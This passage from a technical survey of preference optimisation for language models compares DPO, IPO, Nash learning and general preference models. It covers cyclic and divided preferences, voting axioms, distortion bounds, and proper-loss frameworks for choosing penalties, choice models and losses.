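For a pair with one label, the smoothed loss is lowest when the predicted preference is 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1, the best margin is 2.2, so the log-ratio gap is 2.2/β and β matters again. IPO's target of 0.5 corresponds to ε = 0.38, so for such pairs IPO acts like DPO with very heavy smoothing. But smoothing also distorts well-measured preferences. If many labels show that 80% of judges prefer A, smoothing with ε = 0.1 lowers the prediction to 74%.

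*Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the logarithm in the loss with the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label. This loss can't exceed 1, which limits the damage from one wrong label. But without a cap on the margin, the loss on a pair labeled only once keeps falling as its margin grows, so bounding the loss isn't enough to keep the policy near the reference policy.

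The overfitting argument is correct about the exact optimum of DPO with sparse labels. How much it matters depends on how close training gets to that optimum. A real network shares its weights between pairs, so conflicting labels on similar pairs can keep the margins finite even when each pair has only one label.

### Preferences that go in a circle

The second argument would apply even with unlimited labels. Suppose three equally large groups rank three responses.

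| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each response beats one rival and loses to the other, both times by two to one. This is called a Condorcet cycle, and it arises here even though each judge is consistent. How often real annotators produce such cycles is an empirical question.

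The log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A are each 0.69, so they add up to 2.08, but Bradley–Terry requires them to add up to 0. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, with an average loss of 0.693. A model that predicted the true probabilities would have a loss of 0.637.

In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) study how much of this extra loss a larger network can remove. Part of their upper bound on the loss comes from the network's limited ability to represent scores, and this part shrinks as the network grows. The rest comes from log-odds that don't add up to 0 around triangles of responses, and a larger network can't reduce it. The log-odds for the earlier preferences of 80%, 70% and 60% don't add up to 0 either, even though those preferences don't form a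 cycle.

IPO can't represent a cycle either. It avoids the log-odds, but it still reduces each response to one number, its average win rate, which is 50% for all three responses in this cycle.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model with a preference model. This network reads two responses together and predicts the probability that a person prefers the first, so it can learn that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. With no reward to maximise, they look for a policy that no other policy beats:

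best policy = the policy whose lowest win rate against any opponent is as high as possible

This is a two-player game in which each player chooses a policy and the payoff is that policy's win rate against the other. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies that neither player can improve on alone. The game is symmetric, so the equilibrium policy wins at least 50% of the time against every opponent. In the three-group cycle, the equilibrium policy gives each response with probability one third. A policy that always gives A would lose two thirds of the time to one that always gives C.

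Munos and colleagues argue that the Nash policy also changes more smoothly when the population changes slightly. Suppose the groups make up 34%, 33% and 33% of the population. A's average win rate rises to 50.5%, the highest of the three, so reward maximisation without a penalty always gives A, although 66% of people prefer C to A. The Nash policy gives A, B and C with probabilities of 34%, 32% and 34%. However, the KL penalty makes RLHF less extreme. At β = 0.1 and with a uniform reference policy, RLHF gives A, B and C with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

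Average reward and win rate can disagree even when Bradley–Terry holds. In another of Munos and colleagues' examples, three responses have rewards of 0, 2.20 and 0.69, and the policy must give the first response twice as often as the second. A policy that uses only the first two has an average reward of 0.73, which is higher than the 0.69 from always giving the third. But the third response beats that policy 50.5% of the time. The second response's high reward raises the average reward by more than it raises the chance of winning.

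Finding the equilibrium requires some care. A policy that simply improves against its latest version may go round in circles, from A to C to B and back to A. Munos and colleagues add the KL penalty for both players, which makes the equilibrium unique, and train with a method called Nash-MD. At each step:

- the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the reference policy, made by averaging their log-probabilities
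- the policy moves from this blend towards responses that often beat it.

For a tabular policy, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy after T steps is provably at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). At β = 0.1, this bound falls to 0.1 after about 8,000 steps.

"Nash Learning from Human Feedback" tests several versions of its method on summaries of Reddit posts, with a larger language model as the judge. The judge preferred the best Nash-MD policy to an RLHF policy 59.8% of the time. A policy trained only against its own latest version won 48.9% of its comparisons with RLHF, and one trained only against the starting model won 14.8%. According to the paper, this isn't a fair test of Nash learning against RLHF, because the preference model and the reward model may differ in quality.

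IPO is closely related to this game. Its policy maximises the win rate against whatever produced the training data. If the current policy produces that data, the opponent improves as the policy does. As Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025) note in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, earlier work showed that training IPO on such fresh data amounts to finding a Nash equilibrium through self-play. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that a self-play method equivalent to online IPO converges, but finds that it may be unstable. The paper's remedy is to solve a series of games that each keep the policy close to its previous version.

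The general preference model, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2025, represents cycles without reading every pair of responses together. It gives each response a list of numbers instead of one score. In the simplest version, A has the numbers (a₁, a₂) and B has (b₁, b₂), and

log-odds of A over B = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

If the second number is always 1, this reduces to a₁ − b₁, which is Bradley–Terry. If three responses are instead arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart, each beats the next by the same amount. The length that reproduces the two-to-one cycle exactly is about 0.89. Comparing 100 responses takes only 100 runs of this network, whereas a network that takes pairs as input would need 4,950.

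The methods also differ in what the policy maximises before the KL penalty.

| Method | What the policy maximises | Can it represent a cycle? |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | Average Bradley–Terry score | No |
| IPO on fixed data | Average win rate against the responses in the data | No |
| Nash learning | Win rate against its strongest opponent | Yes |
| General preference model | Average log-odds against an opponent policy | Yes |

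The general preference model handles cyclic preferences, but it still uses log-odds, so near-certain preferences can produce very large values.

### Pooling a divided public

Judges can also disagree without their combined preferences forming a cycle. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judge's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the judge's identity or the instructions the judge received.

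They imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to American colleges. The company asks users whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, which is aid for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of users are from richer families and would lose 1 point of utility from reading about the grant, while the other 20% would gain 10 points. Including it raises average utility by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. But 80% of users prefer the answer without it, so Bradley–Terry gives that answer the higher score. With β = 1 and equal reference probabilities, a model trained with DPO mentions the grant 20% of the time. With β = 0.1, it does so about once in a million answers.

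Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when all pairs are equally common, Bradley–Terry ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of voters who prefer it to each of the others. Their result restates the earlier one that a higher score means a higher average win rate. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang point out that IPO maximises the Borda count directly. RLHF, DPO and IPO therefore all choose the same response as the KL penalty goes to zero, even though IPO doesn't assume Bradley–Terry.

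The Borda count is known to sometimes rank a response above one that a majority prefers. Suppose three voters rank three responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 60% to 40%, and all five voters prefer B to C. A's average win rate is 60%, while B's is (40% + 100%)/2 = 70%. Bradley–Terry ranks by average win rate here, so it puts B above A, although a majority prefers A to either rival. With β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, DPO gives B a probability of 51%, A 38% and C 11%.

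If C weren't in the data, A would rank above B. The three voters who like A best could also put A first by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which would lower B's average win rate to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators have the same incentive to misreport their preferences.

But B isn't obviously the wrong choice, since every voter ranks it first or second, while two of the five rank A last. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry ranks responses by average utility when the hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every response and that noise follows a reasonably ordinary distribution.

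Siththaranjan and colleagues also looked for hidden context in real data. Annotators for Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset judged some pairs by which response was more helpful and others by which was less harmful. The researchers trained reward models on each part and on both together. They measured how often the models preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training, and how often they agreed with annotators about which answers were helpful.

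| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Trained on both, predicting a range of scores | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last model predicts a probability distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. The distribution is wide when annotators who judge helpfulness would like a response and annotators who judge harm would not. The researchers ranked responses by their 1st percentile score, which penalises responses that some annotators would strongly dislike. Without this step, the same model preferred the harmful answer 32.1% of the time, so the improvement came from how they used the distribution. This cautious rule makes sense for safety, but it would let a small minority veto an answer that everyone else likes.

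### Which voting axioms the fit breaks

Social choice theorists judge a voting rule by whether it satisfies certain basic requirements, or axioms. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, test reward learning against two of them:

- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers A to B, A should rank above B.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rule should return that ranking.

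When every response can have any score, Bradley–Terry satisfies the first axiom but not the second, as the example of five voters shows. But reward models have to generalise to new responses, so they compute scores from features of the text. Ge and colleagues prove that when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, fitting it can violate both axioms. This holds for any strictly convex loss that isn't lowest at a margin of 0, including the logistic loss and IPO's squared loss.

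It may seem strange that a fit could overrule a unanimous preference. Suppose responses have two features, detail and warmth, with these values:

| Response | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0.01 |
| E | 0.01 | 0 |

For 60% of judges, detail has a weight of 1 and warmth a weight of 10, so they rank A above B and B above C. For the other 40%, the weights are −1 and 0.5, which reverses that ranking. Both groups prefer D to E. If the data contain equal numbers of A–B, A–C, B–C and D–E comparisons, the best logistic fit has weights of about 0.24 for detail and 0.06 for warmth, yet it ranks E above D. The comparisons among A, B and C largely determine the weights because they involve large differences in the features, and misranking D and E barely worsens the fit.

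The theorem is less alarming than it sounds. An axiom counts any reversal as a violation, even when the two options are nearly identical, as D and E are in this example. The theorem also assumes fixed features, while DPO trains the whole network.

Ge and colleagues prove that when scores are weighted sums of features, any rule that uses only the majority's choice on each pair must violate Pareto optimality. They construct a different rule that satisfies both axioms. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes another algorithm that violates the axioms less often than Bradley–Terry does with the same kind of scores.

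### How much satisfaction is lost

Axioms don't show how much worse off people are. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang measure this with distortion, the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method delivers, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that users may get only half the satisfaction they could have had. In their model, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each user follows Bradley–Terry with utilities of their own:

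P(the user prefers A to B) = σ(k × (utility of A − utility of B))

The number k measures how decisive users are. If a user picks their least favourite response over their favourite in 1% of comparisons, k is 4.6.

Even with unlimited data, some loss is unavoidable if each user makes only one comparison. Suppose 19% of users give response A a utility of 1 and every other response 0, while the other 81% give A a utility of 0 and every other response 0.1. With k = 4.6, the minority chooses A 99% of the time, and the majority rejects it only 61% of the time. A therefore wins about half of its comparisons, as does every other response. No method could tell from this data that A has a higher average utility, about 0.19 compared with 0.08 for the others.

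From examples like this, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

which is 2.34 for k = 4.6. Nash learning achieves this figure exactly, with or without a limit on the KL divergence. RLHF and DPO do worse. Without a KL limit, their distortion is at most the square of the formula, or 5.5 for k = 4.6, and for large k it can be about twice that of Nash learning.

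With a KL limit, the distortion of RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially with k. In the construction behind this result, almost all comparisons involve a popular response C, so judges rarely compare two other responses, A and B, with each other. The fitted scores are accurate for C but put A and B in the wrong order. The reference policy almost never produces C, and the KL limit keeps it rare, so the trained policy mostly produces A or B and favors the worse of the two.

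This construction requires the compared responses to come from a very different distribution than the reference policy's. Yang and colleagues leave open what happens when the two distributions are the same. The condition is plausible because developers often take their pairs from other models, as the Apertus developers did. All of these figures are worst cases, and a typical population may lose much less.

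### Any single policy must aggregate somehow

Defenders of a single score can reply that any policy that gives everyone the same answers has to compromise, whatever its developers assume about preferences. The lower bound on distortion supports this reply, because it applies to every method that sees one comparison per user. Siththaranjan and colleagues, like Procaccia and colleagues, prove that comparisons alone can't always reveal average utility. Average utility isn't a neutral standard, since maximising it gives the most influence to people with the most extreme preferences.

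Nash learning is also a compromise. In the three-group cycle, a policy that always answers A gives a third of people their first choice, a third their second and a third their last. The Nash policy chooses at random among the three answers, which produces the same proportions on average but gives every group the same chance of getting its favourite. Users may not want a chatbot that answers the same question differently at random.

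The reply shows that some compromise is necessary, but it doesn't justify the one built into Bradley–Terry. A developer who fits one score adopts something close to a Borda count, usually without having decided to, and the result depends on which responses happened to be in the data. The need to compromise also depends on how much information the model has about the user. A college chatbot that first asks about family income can mention the Pell Grant only to students from poorer families.

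## The case that DPO needs neither Bradley–Terry nor a convex loss

Developers mostly use a reward model to tell better responses from worse ones, and rarely need to know how often judges would agree. Sun and colleagues therefore argue that a reward only has to put responses in the right order, a property they call order consistency. On this view, any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward works as well as the reward itself, and Bradley–Terry is just one way to find the order.

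This is correct for some uses. A developer who generates 128 responses and keeps the one with the highest reward will keep the same one after doubling or cubing all the rewards.

Sun and colleagues also propose a simpler reward model that ignores the pairing. A classifier takes one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison, and the reward is the predicted log-odds of winning. In the earlier example of three responses with average win rates of 70%, 45% and 35%, the rewards would be 0.85, −0.20 and −0.62. Bradley–Terry ranks the three in the same order, but the gaps between its rewards are about two thirds as large.

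They prove that if annotators are usually right, a model that agrees with almost all the labels also ranks almost all pairs correctly. But the proof requires agreement with more than 85% of the labels. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so if they judged independently, no model can match more than about 84% of their individual labels.

### Why the order isn't enough

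The best policy under a KL penalty is proportional to π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β), so it depends on the size of the reward differences as well as the order of the rewards. The table uses the three-colour example again, with β = 0.1. Each policy is the best one for the rewards in its row. The last column gives the average true reward minus the KL penalty.

| Rewards used in training | Red, blue, yellow | Average true reward | After the penalty |
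|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 50%, 30%, 20% | 0.070 | 0.070 |
| 0, 0.1, 0.2 (the true rewards) | 18%, 29%, 53% | 0.135 | 0.103 |
| 0, 0.19, 0.2 | 13%, 50%, 37% | 0.125 | 0.093 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 0%, 0%, 100% | 0.200 | 0.039 |

All three sets of rewards have the right order, but they produce very different policies. The last policy does worse than no training at all by the standard RLHF uses.

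*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves the weaker claim that training on any reward that orders responses correctly gives a higher average true reward than the reference policy, unless all responses are equally good. The third column of the table is consistent with this result. The theorem ignores the penalty and guarantees only an improvement, not the best policy.

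Developers can deal with the scale by choosing how far the policy may move rather than β. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, points out that with a fixed limit on the divergence from the reference policy, multiplying every reward by 10 doesn't change the optimal policy, because β adjusts to compensate. But the spacing between rewards still matters. The policies in the second and third rows are almost equally far from the reference policy, with a KL divergence of about 0.32 each, yet one outputs "yellow" 53% of the time and the other 37%. So the rewards have to be correct except for a shift and a change of scale, which is a much stronger requirement than getting their order right.

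### A family of convex losses

Tang and colleagues keep the reward difference but drop the assumption about how that difference relates to preference probabilities. They treat each preference pair as a classification problem, in which the policy is right if the preferred response has the higher implicit reward. Counting the errors gives a loss that is flat almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't reduce it. Statisticians usually replace such a count with a smoother curve, and each choice of curve gives a way to train the policy.

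| Loss | Formula for margin Δ | Existing method | Effect on a pair with a large margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−Δ)) | DPO | Raises the margin ever more slowly |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − Δ) | SLiC | None above a margin of 1 |
| Squared | (Δ − 1)² | IPO | Pulls the margin back to 1 |
| Exponential | e^(−Δ) | – | Raises the margin ever more slowly |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − Δ)² | – | None above a margin of 1 |
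| Savage | σ(−Δ)² | – | Raises the margin ever more slowly |

The original version of SLiC, a 2023 method, also includes a supervised loss. Using a target of 1 for IPO instead of the usual 0.5 only rescales β. All of these losses except the Savage loss are convex.

Tang and colleagues require the loss to slope downwards at a margin of 0, so that training starts by favouring the preferred response. Close to the reference policy, the smooth losses then behave much like the squared loss. For a small margin,

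f(Δ) ≈ f(0) + f′(0)Δ + ½f″(0)Δ²

The second term rewards agreement with the label, and the third discourages large margins. For a given β, the balance between them depends on |f″(0)/f′(0)|, which is 1 for the squared loss and 0.5 for the logistic loss. Near the start of training, DPO with β = 0.2 therefore resembles the squared loss with β = 0.1.

This construction does not require Bradley–Terry. Tang and colleagues attribute the reward difference to the RLHF objective instead, because maximising a reward already assumes that all responses can be put in a single ranking.

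### Separating the penalty, the choice model and the loss

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Foundations for Preference Optimization*, later presented at ICML 2026 as *DPO Unchained*, drop convexity as well. They divide DPO into a penalty that turns the policy into a reward, a choice model that turns reward differences into probabilities, and a loss that compares those probabilities with the labels. DPO uses the KL divergence, the sigmoid and the negative logarithm for these parts, respectively, and the three functions are closely related. They ask how freely developers can change each part.

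Their main requirement is that losses be proper, which means that predicting the true probability gives the lowest expected loss. Suppose 80% of judges prefer A and the model predicts q. If the loss is (1 − q)² when A wins and q² when B wins, the expected loss is lowest at q = 0.8, so this loss is proper. If the loss is 1 − q when A wins and q when B wins, the expected loss is 0.8 − 0.6q. This is lowest at q = 1, so the second loss isn't proper and rewards exaggerating the preference for A.

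Theorem 4.1 applies the same requirement to the penalty, so for any policy, the penalty must be lowest when the reference policy is that policy. Otherwise, a developer who trained in two stages would have no reason to use the first stage's result as the reference for the second. For penalties built from proper losses, this requirement means that the part involving the reference policy is a Bregman divergence, the gap between a convex function and its tangent. The convex function Σ p log p gives the KL divergence, and Σ p² gives the squared distance between the two policies.

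Any remaining part must be constant. Cross-entropy, −Σ π(y) log π_ref(y), also meets the requirement, but it equals the KL divergence plus the policy's entropy. If cross-entropy were the penalty, the best policy would normally give the same response every time.

### Why the KL divergence is special

In DPO, a response's implicit reward depends only on that response's own probabilities, so computing the loss doesn't involve any other responses. A loss is separable if the loss for each response depends only on the probability given to that response. Zhou and colleagues prove in Theorem 5.1 that with at least three responses, the logarithm is the only separable proper loss.

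The reason is easiest to see with smooth losses. If the true probabilities are p and the predictions are q, the expected loss is Σ p_i ℓ_i(q_i). It must be lowest at q = p, subject to the predictions adding up to 1, so p_i ℓ_i′(p_i) must be the same for every response. With three responses, we can change the first and third probabilities while keeping the second fixed. This leaves the second response's value unchanged, so the shared value must be a constant, −K. Then ℓ_i′(p) = −K/p, and ℓ_i(p) is −K log p plus a constant. With only two responses, changing one probability always changes the other, and other losses are possible.

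This restricts developers less than it might seem. With the squared distance as the penalty, the reward for a response is 2β(π(y) − π_ref(y)) plus a constant shared by all responses to the prompt, which cancels as log Z does. But the squared distance is useless because a long response might have a probability of 10^−40, and almost any change to that probability would leave the margin at practically 0.

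Zhou and colleagues suggest treating each response as a separate yes-or-no question and adding up the losses, which preserves properness. With log loss, this replaces each response's log-probability with its log-odds, as in ORPO, a variant of DPO. The log-odds and log-probability are almost equal for whole responses with tiny probabilities. The theorem also doesn't apply to the forward KL and Jensen–Shannon penalties described earlier, because they don't come from proper losses in this sense. Each response's reward under these penalties still depends only on its own probabilities.

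### A choice theory with lotteries and abstention

For the choice model, Zhou and colleagues adapt a theory from a 1989 book by Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky, in which judges may abstain. Its main assumptions are:

- Judges never abstain between a response and an identical copy.
- If one response beats two others, or loses to both, without abstentions, judges don't abstain between those two either.
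- If judges prefer A to B, a chain of comparisons without abstentions leads from A to B, and each response in it is at least as popular as the next.
- If A beats B at least as often as D beats E, and B beats C at least as often as E beats F, then A beats C at least as often as D beats F. If judges don't abstain among A, B and C, or between D and E or E and F, they don't abstain between D and F.

The last assumption is called monotonicity. From these assumptions, Theorem 4.2 derives

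P(A beats B) = F(u(A) − u(B))

where u gives each response a utility and F is strictly increasing. F(z) + F(−z) is at most 1, and anything missing is the probability of abstention. Bradley–Terry is the case where F is the sigmoid and nobody abstains.

F can be any increasing curve, but the formula still gives each response a single score, so it can't fit the earlier preferences of 80%, 70% and 60%, or a Condorcet cycle. The theory therefore replaces Bradley–Terry with a broader class of score models, but the objection that a single score can't represent a divided population still applies.

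The assumptions also let judges abstain when two responses are far apart in utility, but not when they are close. This is unrealistic, because people often call close comparisons ties.

The original theory requires responses at every level of quality, which a finite set can't provide. Zhou and colleagues fill the gaps with lotteries. If one response beats B 30% of the time and another beats it 70% of the time, a lottery that shows the second with probability 0.75 and the first otherwise beats B 60% of the time. They assume monotonicity for lotteries as well as for single responses.

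That assumption is too strong, because even Bradley–Terry violates it. Suppose A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, A then beats C 94% of the time. A coin flip between A and C beats B half the time, so it is as good as B. Monotonicity then requires the coin flip and B to do equally well against C. But B beats C 80% of the time, while the coin flip beats C only ½ × 94% + ½ × 50% = 72% of the time. The paper assumes monotonicity for only one lottery probability, but similar examples rule out every value between 0 and 1. Assuming monotonicity for responses alone, together with the original theory's richness condition, would be safer and leads to the same formula.

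### Any loss with any choice model

The boldest claim, based on Theorem 4.3, concerns training losses of the form ψ(−Δ), where Δ is the margin and ψ is strictly increasing, so that a larger margin always gives a lower loss. DPO uses ψ(z) = log(1 + e^z). According to Zhou and colleagues, developers can combine any such ψ, convex or not, with any choice model in their class.

The proof constructs a proper loss from two halves. Let q be the predicted probability that the first response wins, ℓ₁(q) the loss if it does, and ℓ₀(q) the loss if it doesn't. The appendix sets

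ℓ₀(q) = ψ(F⁻¹(q))

and then finds ℓ₁ from the condition for properness:

ℓ₁′(q) = −((1 − q)/q) × ℓ₀′(q)

This works for any strictly increasing ψ and F, but not for IPO, whose loss rises again once the margin passes its target. Zhou and colleagues describe IPO as a proper squared loss with its tails removed, and warn that optimisation may run into problems outside the proper range. The hinge loss doesn't strictly qualify either, since it is flat above a margin of 1.

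The theorem is correct, but the training loss uses only ℓ₀. When the first response wins, training swaps the responses and applies ℓ₀ instead of using ℓ₁. This is the same as using ℓ₁ if the loss is symmetric and nobody abstains, as in DPO. For other losses, the existence of a suitable ℓ₁ doesn't show that training recovers the right probabilities.

### A test on one pair

Consider a single pair whose first response wins with probability η. The expected training loss is

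η ψ(−Δ) + (1 − η) ψ(Δ)

If ψ is smooth and the loss has a finite minimum, the slope there is 0, which gives

η/(1 − η) = ψ′(Δ)/ψ′(−Δ)

F doesn't appear in this equation, so the margin that training finds depends only on ψ and the true preference probability. Choosing ψ therefore also determines how to convert margins back into probabilities. The table shows the best margin for three preference probabilities. The last column shows how often the policy gives the first response if 80% of judges prefer it, β is 1 and the reference policy gives both responses equal probability.

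| Loss | ψ(z) | η = 0.6 | η = 0.8 | η = 0.99 | Policy at η = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + e^z) | 0.41 | 1.39 | 4.60 | 80% |
| Savage | σ(z)² | 0.41 | 1.39 | 4.60 | 80% |
| Exponential | e^z | 0.20 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 67% |
| IPO | (z + ½)² | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 57% |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 + z) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| Sigmoid | σ(z) | None | None | None | 100% |

For the logistic loss, the ratio of slopes is e^Δ, so the best margin at η = 0.8 is log 4. For the exponential loss, the ratio is e^(2Δ), so the best margin is half as large. Halving the margin is equivalent to doubling β, so it does little harm if the developer tunes β anyway.

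The hinge loss isn't smooth at a margin of 1, so the slope equation doesn't apply there. At η = 0.8, the expected loss is 1 − 0.6Δ up to a margin of 1 and 0.2(1 + Δ) above it. The minimum is at 1 for this and any other preference above 50%, so the policy learns which response is better but not by how much.

The sigmoid loss also satisfies the paper's conditions, but its slope is the same at Δ and −Δ, so the ratio is always 1 and never reaches 4. The expected loss, 0.8 − 0.6σ(Δ), therefore keeps falling as the margin grows. This is the loss that rewarded exaggeration above, with q = σ(Δ). At the exact optimum, the policy never gives the less popular response, whatever β is. This happens with the sigmoid loss even when judges are split 60 to 40, while DPO has the problem only when they are unanimous.

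Suppose a developer keeps DPO's logistic loss but adopts Thurstone's Case V as the choice model. Training still finds a margin of 1.39 for an 80% preference. On the normal curve, that margin implies a 92% preference, and the correct margin for 80% is 0.84. Theorem 4.3 allows this combination, but training with it doesn't recover the true preference.

Adding the missing half of the loss would fix this. If ψ is exponential and F is the sigmoid, the appendix's formula gives a loss of e^Δ when the first response loses and −Δ, up to a constant, when it wins. At η = 0.8, the expected loss is −0.8Δ + 0.2e^Δ, which is lowest at log 4, as Bradley–Terry requires. Because the order of the two responses is arbitrary, the developer should average over both orders, which gives ½(e^(−Δ) − Δ), where Δ is now the preferred response's margin. This loss also recovers log 4, but it is not the exponential loss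 the developer chose.

Zhou and colleagues distinguish between symmetric and asymmetric losses, and their construction in Theorem 4.4 handles both correctly. It derives the choice model from the loss itself, so that ψ′ = F. At the best margin, the ratio of the first response's wins to the second's is then F(Δ)/F(−Δ), which is right even if some judges abstain.

The Rao–Kupper model of ties, with ties counted as abstentions, satisfies the inequality for F but violates the assumption that judges never abstain between identical responses. With ν = 3 and worths of 4 and 1, for example, A wins 57% of comparisons and B wins 8%. Ordinary DPO, trained only on the comparisons with a winner, finds a margin of 2.01, while the loss from Theorem 4.4, log(1 + e^(−Δ)/3), finds the correct margin of log 4 ≈ 1.39. But in this construction, the developer can't choose the loss and the choice model separately,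 and can't use a non-convex loss, because F is increasing and ψ must therefore be convex.

### Offsets and length correction

Some variants of DPO subtract a constant from the margin. SimPO, from 2024, uses −log σ(Δ − γ) with a positive γ, which requires a clear lead for the preferred response. Zhou and colleagues show that adding a constant to ℓ₁ keeps a loss proper and produces this kind of offset, so they count it as part of their framework.

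However, the 2025 version of the paper seems to get the sign of SimPO's offset wrong. The choice model that matches this offset is F(z) = σ(z + γ). If γ = 1, two equally good responses would each beat the other 73% of the time, which is impossible. The condition F(z) + F(−z) ≤ 1 allows only offsets in the opposite direction, such as the one for Rao–Kupper ties. The slope equation still shows that SimPO's offset exaggerates preferences. With γ = 1, the best margin for an 80% preference rises from 1.39 to 2.15.

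Other variants correct for length, because longer responses tend to have lower probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a 100-token response has a log-probability of −69.3, compared with −6.9 for a 10-token response. Zhou and colleagues derive corrections by finding the single number that best represents all of a response's token probabilities. Under the KL divergence, this is their geometric mean. Its logarithm is the response's log-probability divided by its length, as in SimPO, and equals −0.69 for both responses. The Itakura–Saito divergence, another Bregman divergence, gives the harmonic mean, which leads to another common correction that adds a term proportional to length.

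This explains where the formulas come from, but it doesn't preserve DPO's original derivation. Suppose a policy can give four responses of two tokens each, and every token has probability 0.5. Each response then has probability 0.25, but the geometric mean of its token probabilities is 0.5. The four means sum to 2 instead of 1, so they don't form a policy. A loss based on them can still work well, but the proof that it finds the best policy under the KL penalty no longer applies.

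### What convexity does and doesn't secure

For a single pair, convexity isn't necessary even to get the order right. The expected loss at a margin of Δ minus the expected loss at −Δ is

(2η − 1) × (ψ(−Δ) − ψ(Δ))

If most judges prefer the first response, 2η − 1 is positive. For a positive Δ, the other factor is negative because ψ is increasing. A positive margin therefore has a lower expected loss than a negative margin of the same size. This supports Zhou and colleagues' position on convexity and helps explain why order consistency is so easy to meet.

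Convexity doesn't guarantee accurate probabilities either. The hinge loss is convex but recovers only which response people prefer, not how strongly they prefer it. The Savage loss recovers the same margins as DPO even though it isn't convex. Reid and Williamson (2010), in *Convexity of Proper Composite Binary Losses*, show that convexity depends on how a proper loss combines with its link, the curve that relates scores to probabilities. For example, the squared error (1 − q)² becomes IPO's convex loss, (½ − Δ)², with the straight line q = ½ + Δ, but becomes the Savage loss, σ(−Δ)², with the sigmoid. Each proper loss has a canonical link that makes it convex, as *Binary Losses for Density Ratio Estimation* (2024) also describes, but people's choices need not follow that curve.

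Convexity does make optimisation easier with a tabular or log-linear policy, because training can't get stuck at a suboptimal local minimum. It also means that the loss never gets flatter as the policy ranks a pair more wrongly. The steepness of the Savage loss, which isn't convex, falls from 0.25 at a margin of 0 to 0.03 at −4, whereas that of the logistic loss rises from 0.5 to 0.98. Pairs that the policy ranks badly wrong therefore have little effect on training with the Savage loss, which helps if those pairs are mislabelled but otherwise leaves the policy's mistakes largely uncorrected.

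The logistic and Savage losses can also give different fits when no scores match the data. For the preferences of 80%, 70% and 60%, the logistic loss gives 67%, 57% and 73%, while the Savage loss gives 67%, 59% and 75%. The difference here is far smaller than the errors both make by assuming a single score.

Nishimori and colleagues recommend some non-convex losses because they tolerate wrong labels. They call a loss symmetric if its values at Δ and −Δ always add up to the same constant, which is a different property from the symmetry of a proper loss. The sigmoid loss is an example, since σ(−Δ) + σ(Δ) = 1. If a fraction ε of labels are flipped at random, the expected loss becomes

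(1 − 2ε) × original expected loss + ε

With the sigmoid loss, flipping a fraction ε of the labels doesn't change the best policy as long as ε is below one half. With the logistic loss, flipping 10% of labels has the same effect as label smoothing with ε = 0.1, and lowers the best margin for an 80% preference from 1.39 to 1.05. The sigmoid loss avoids this error only because it has no finite best margin, with or without flipped labels, so its margins don't reflect the strength of a preference.

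The non-convex loss that Zhou and colleagues use in a toy experiment has a milder form of this problem. It follows the exponential loss for most margins but flattens out for pairs ranked wrongly by a large margin. In the three versions they plot, the best margin is infinite for preferences above 69%, 90% and 96% respectively.

### Learning the curve from the data

A developer who doubts Bradley–Terry could also estimate F instead of choosing it, and Kallus shows how to do this while training a policy. For each candidate policy, the simplest method finds the non-decreasing curve from margins to win rates that makes the labels most probable. It then selects the policy whose curve fits best. This can make the loss surface rough, so a second method estimates the curve by averaging the labels of pairs with similar margins.

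Comparisons among three or more responses reveal more than their order, even when the curve that turns score differences into win probabilities is unknown. If A beats B as often as B beats C, the two score differences are equal whatever the curve, so A's score is twice as far from C's as from B's. Order consistency leaves the spacing and scale of the scores open, but with enough comparisons of this kind, the data determine the spacing, and the limit on divergence from the reference policy sets the scale.

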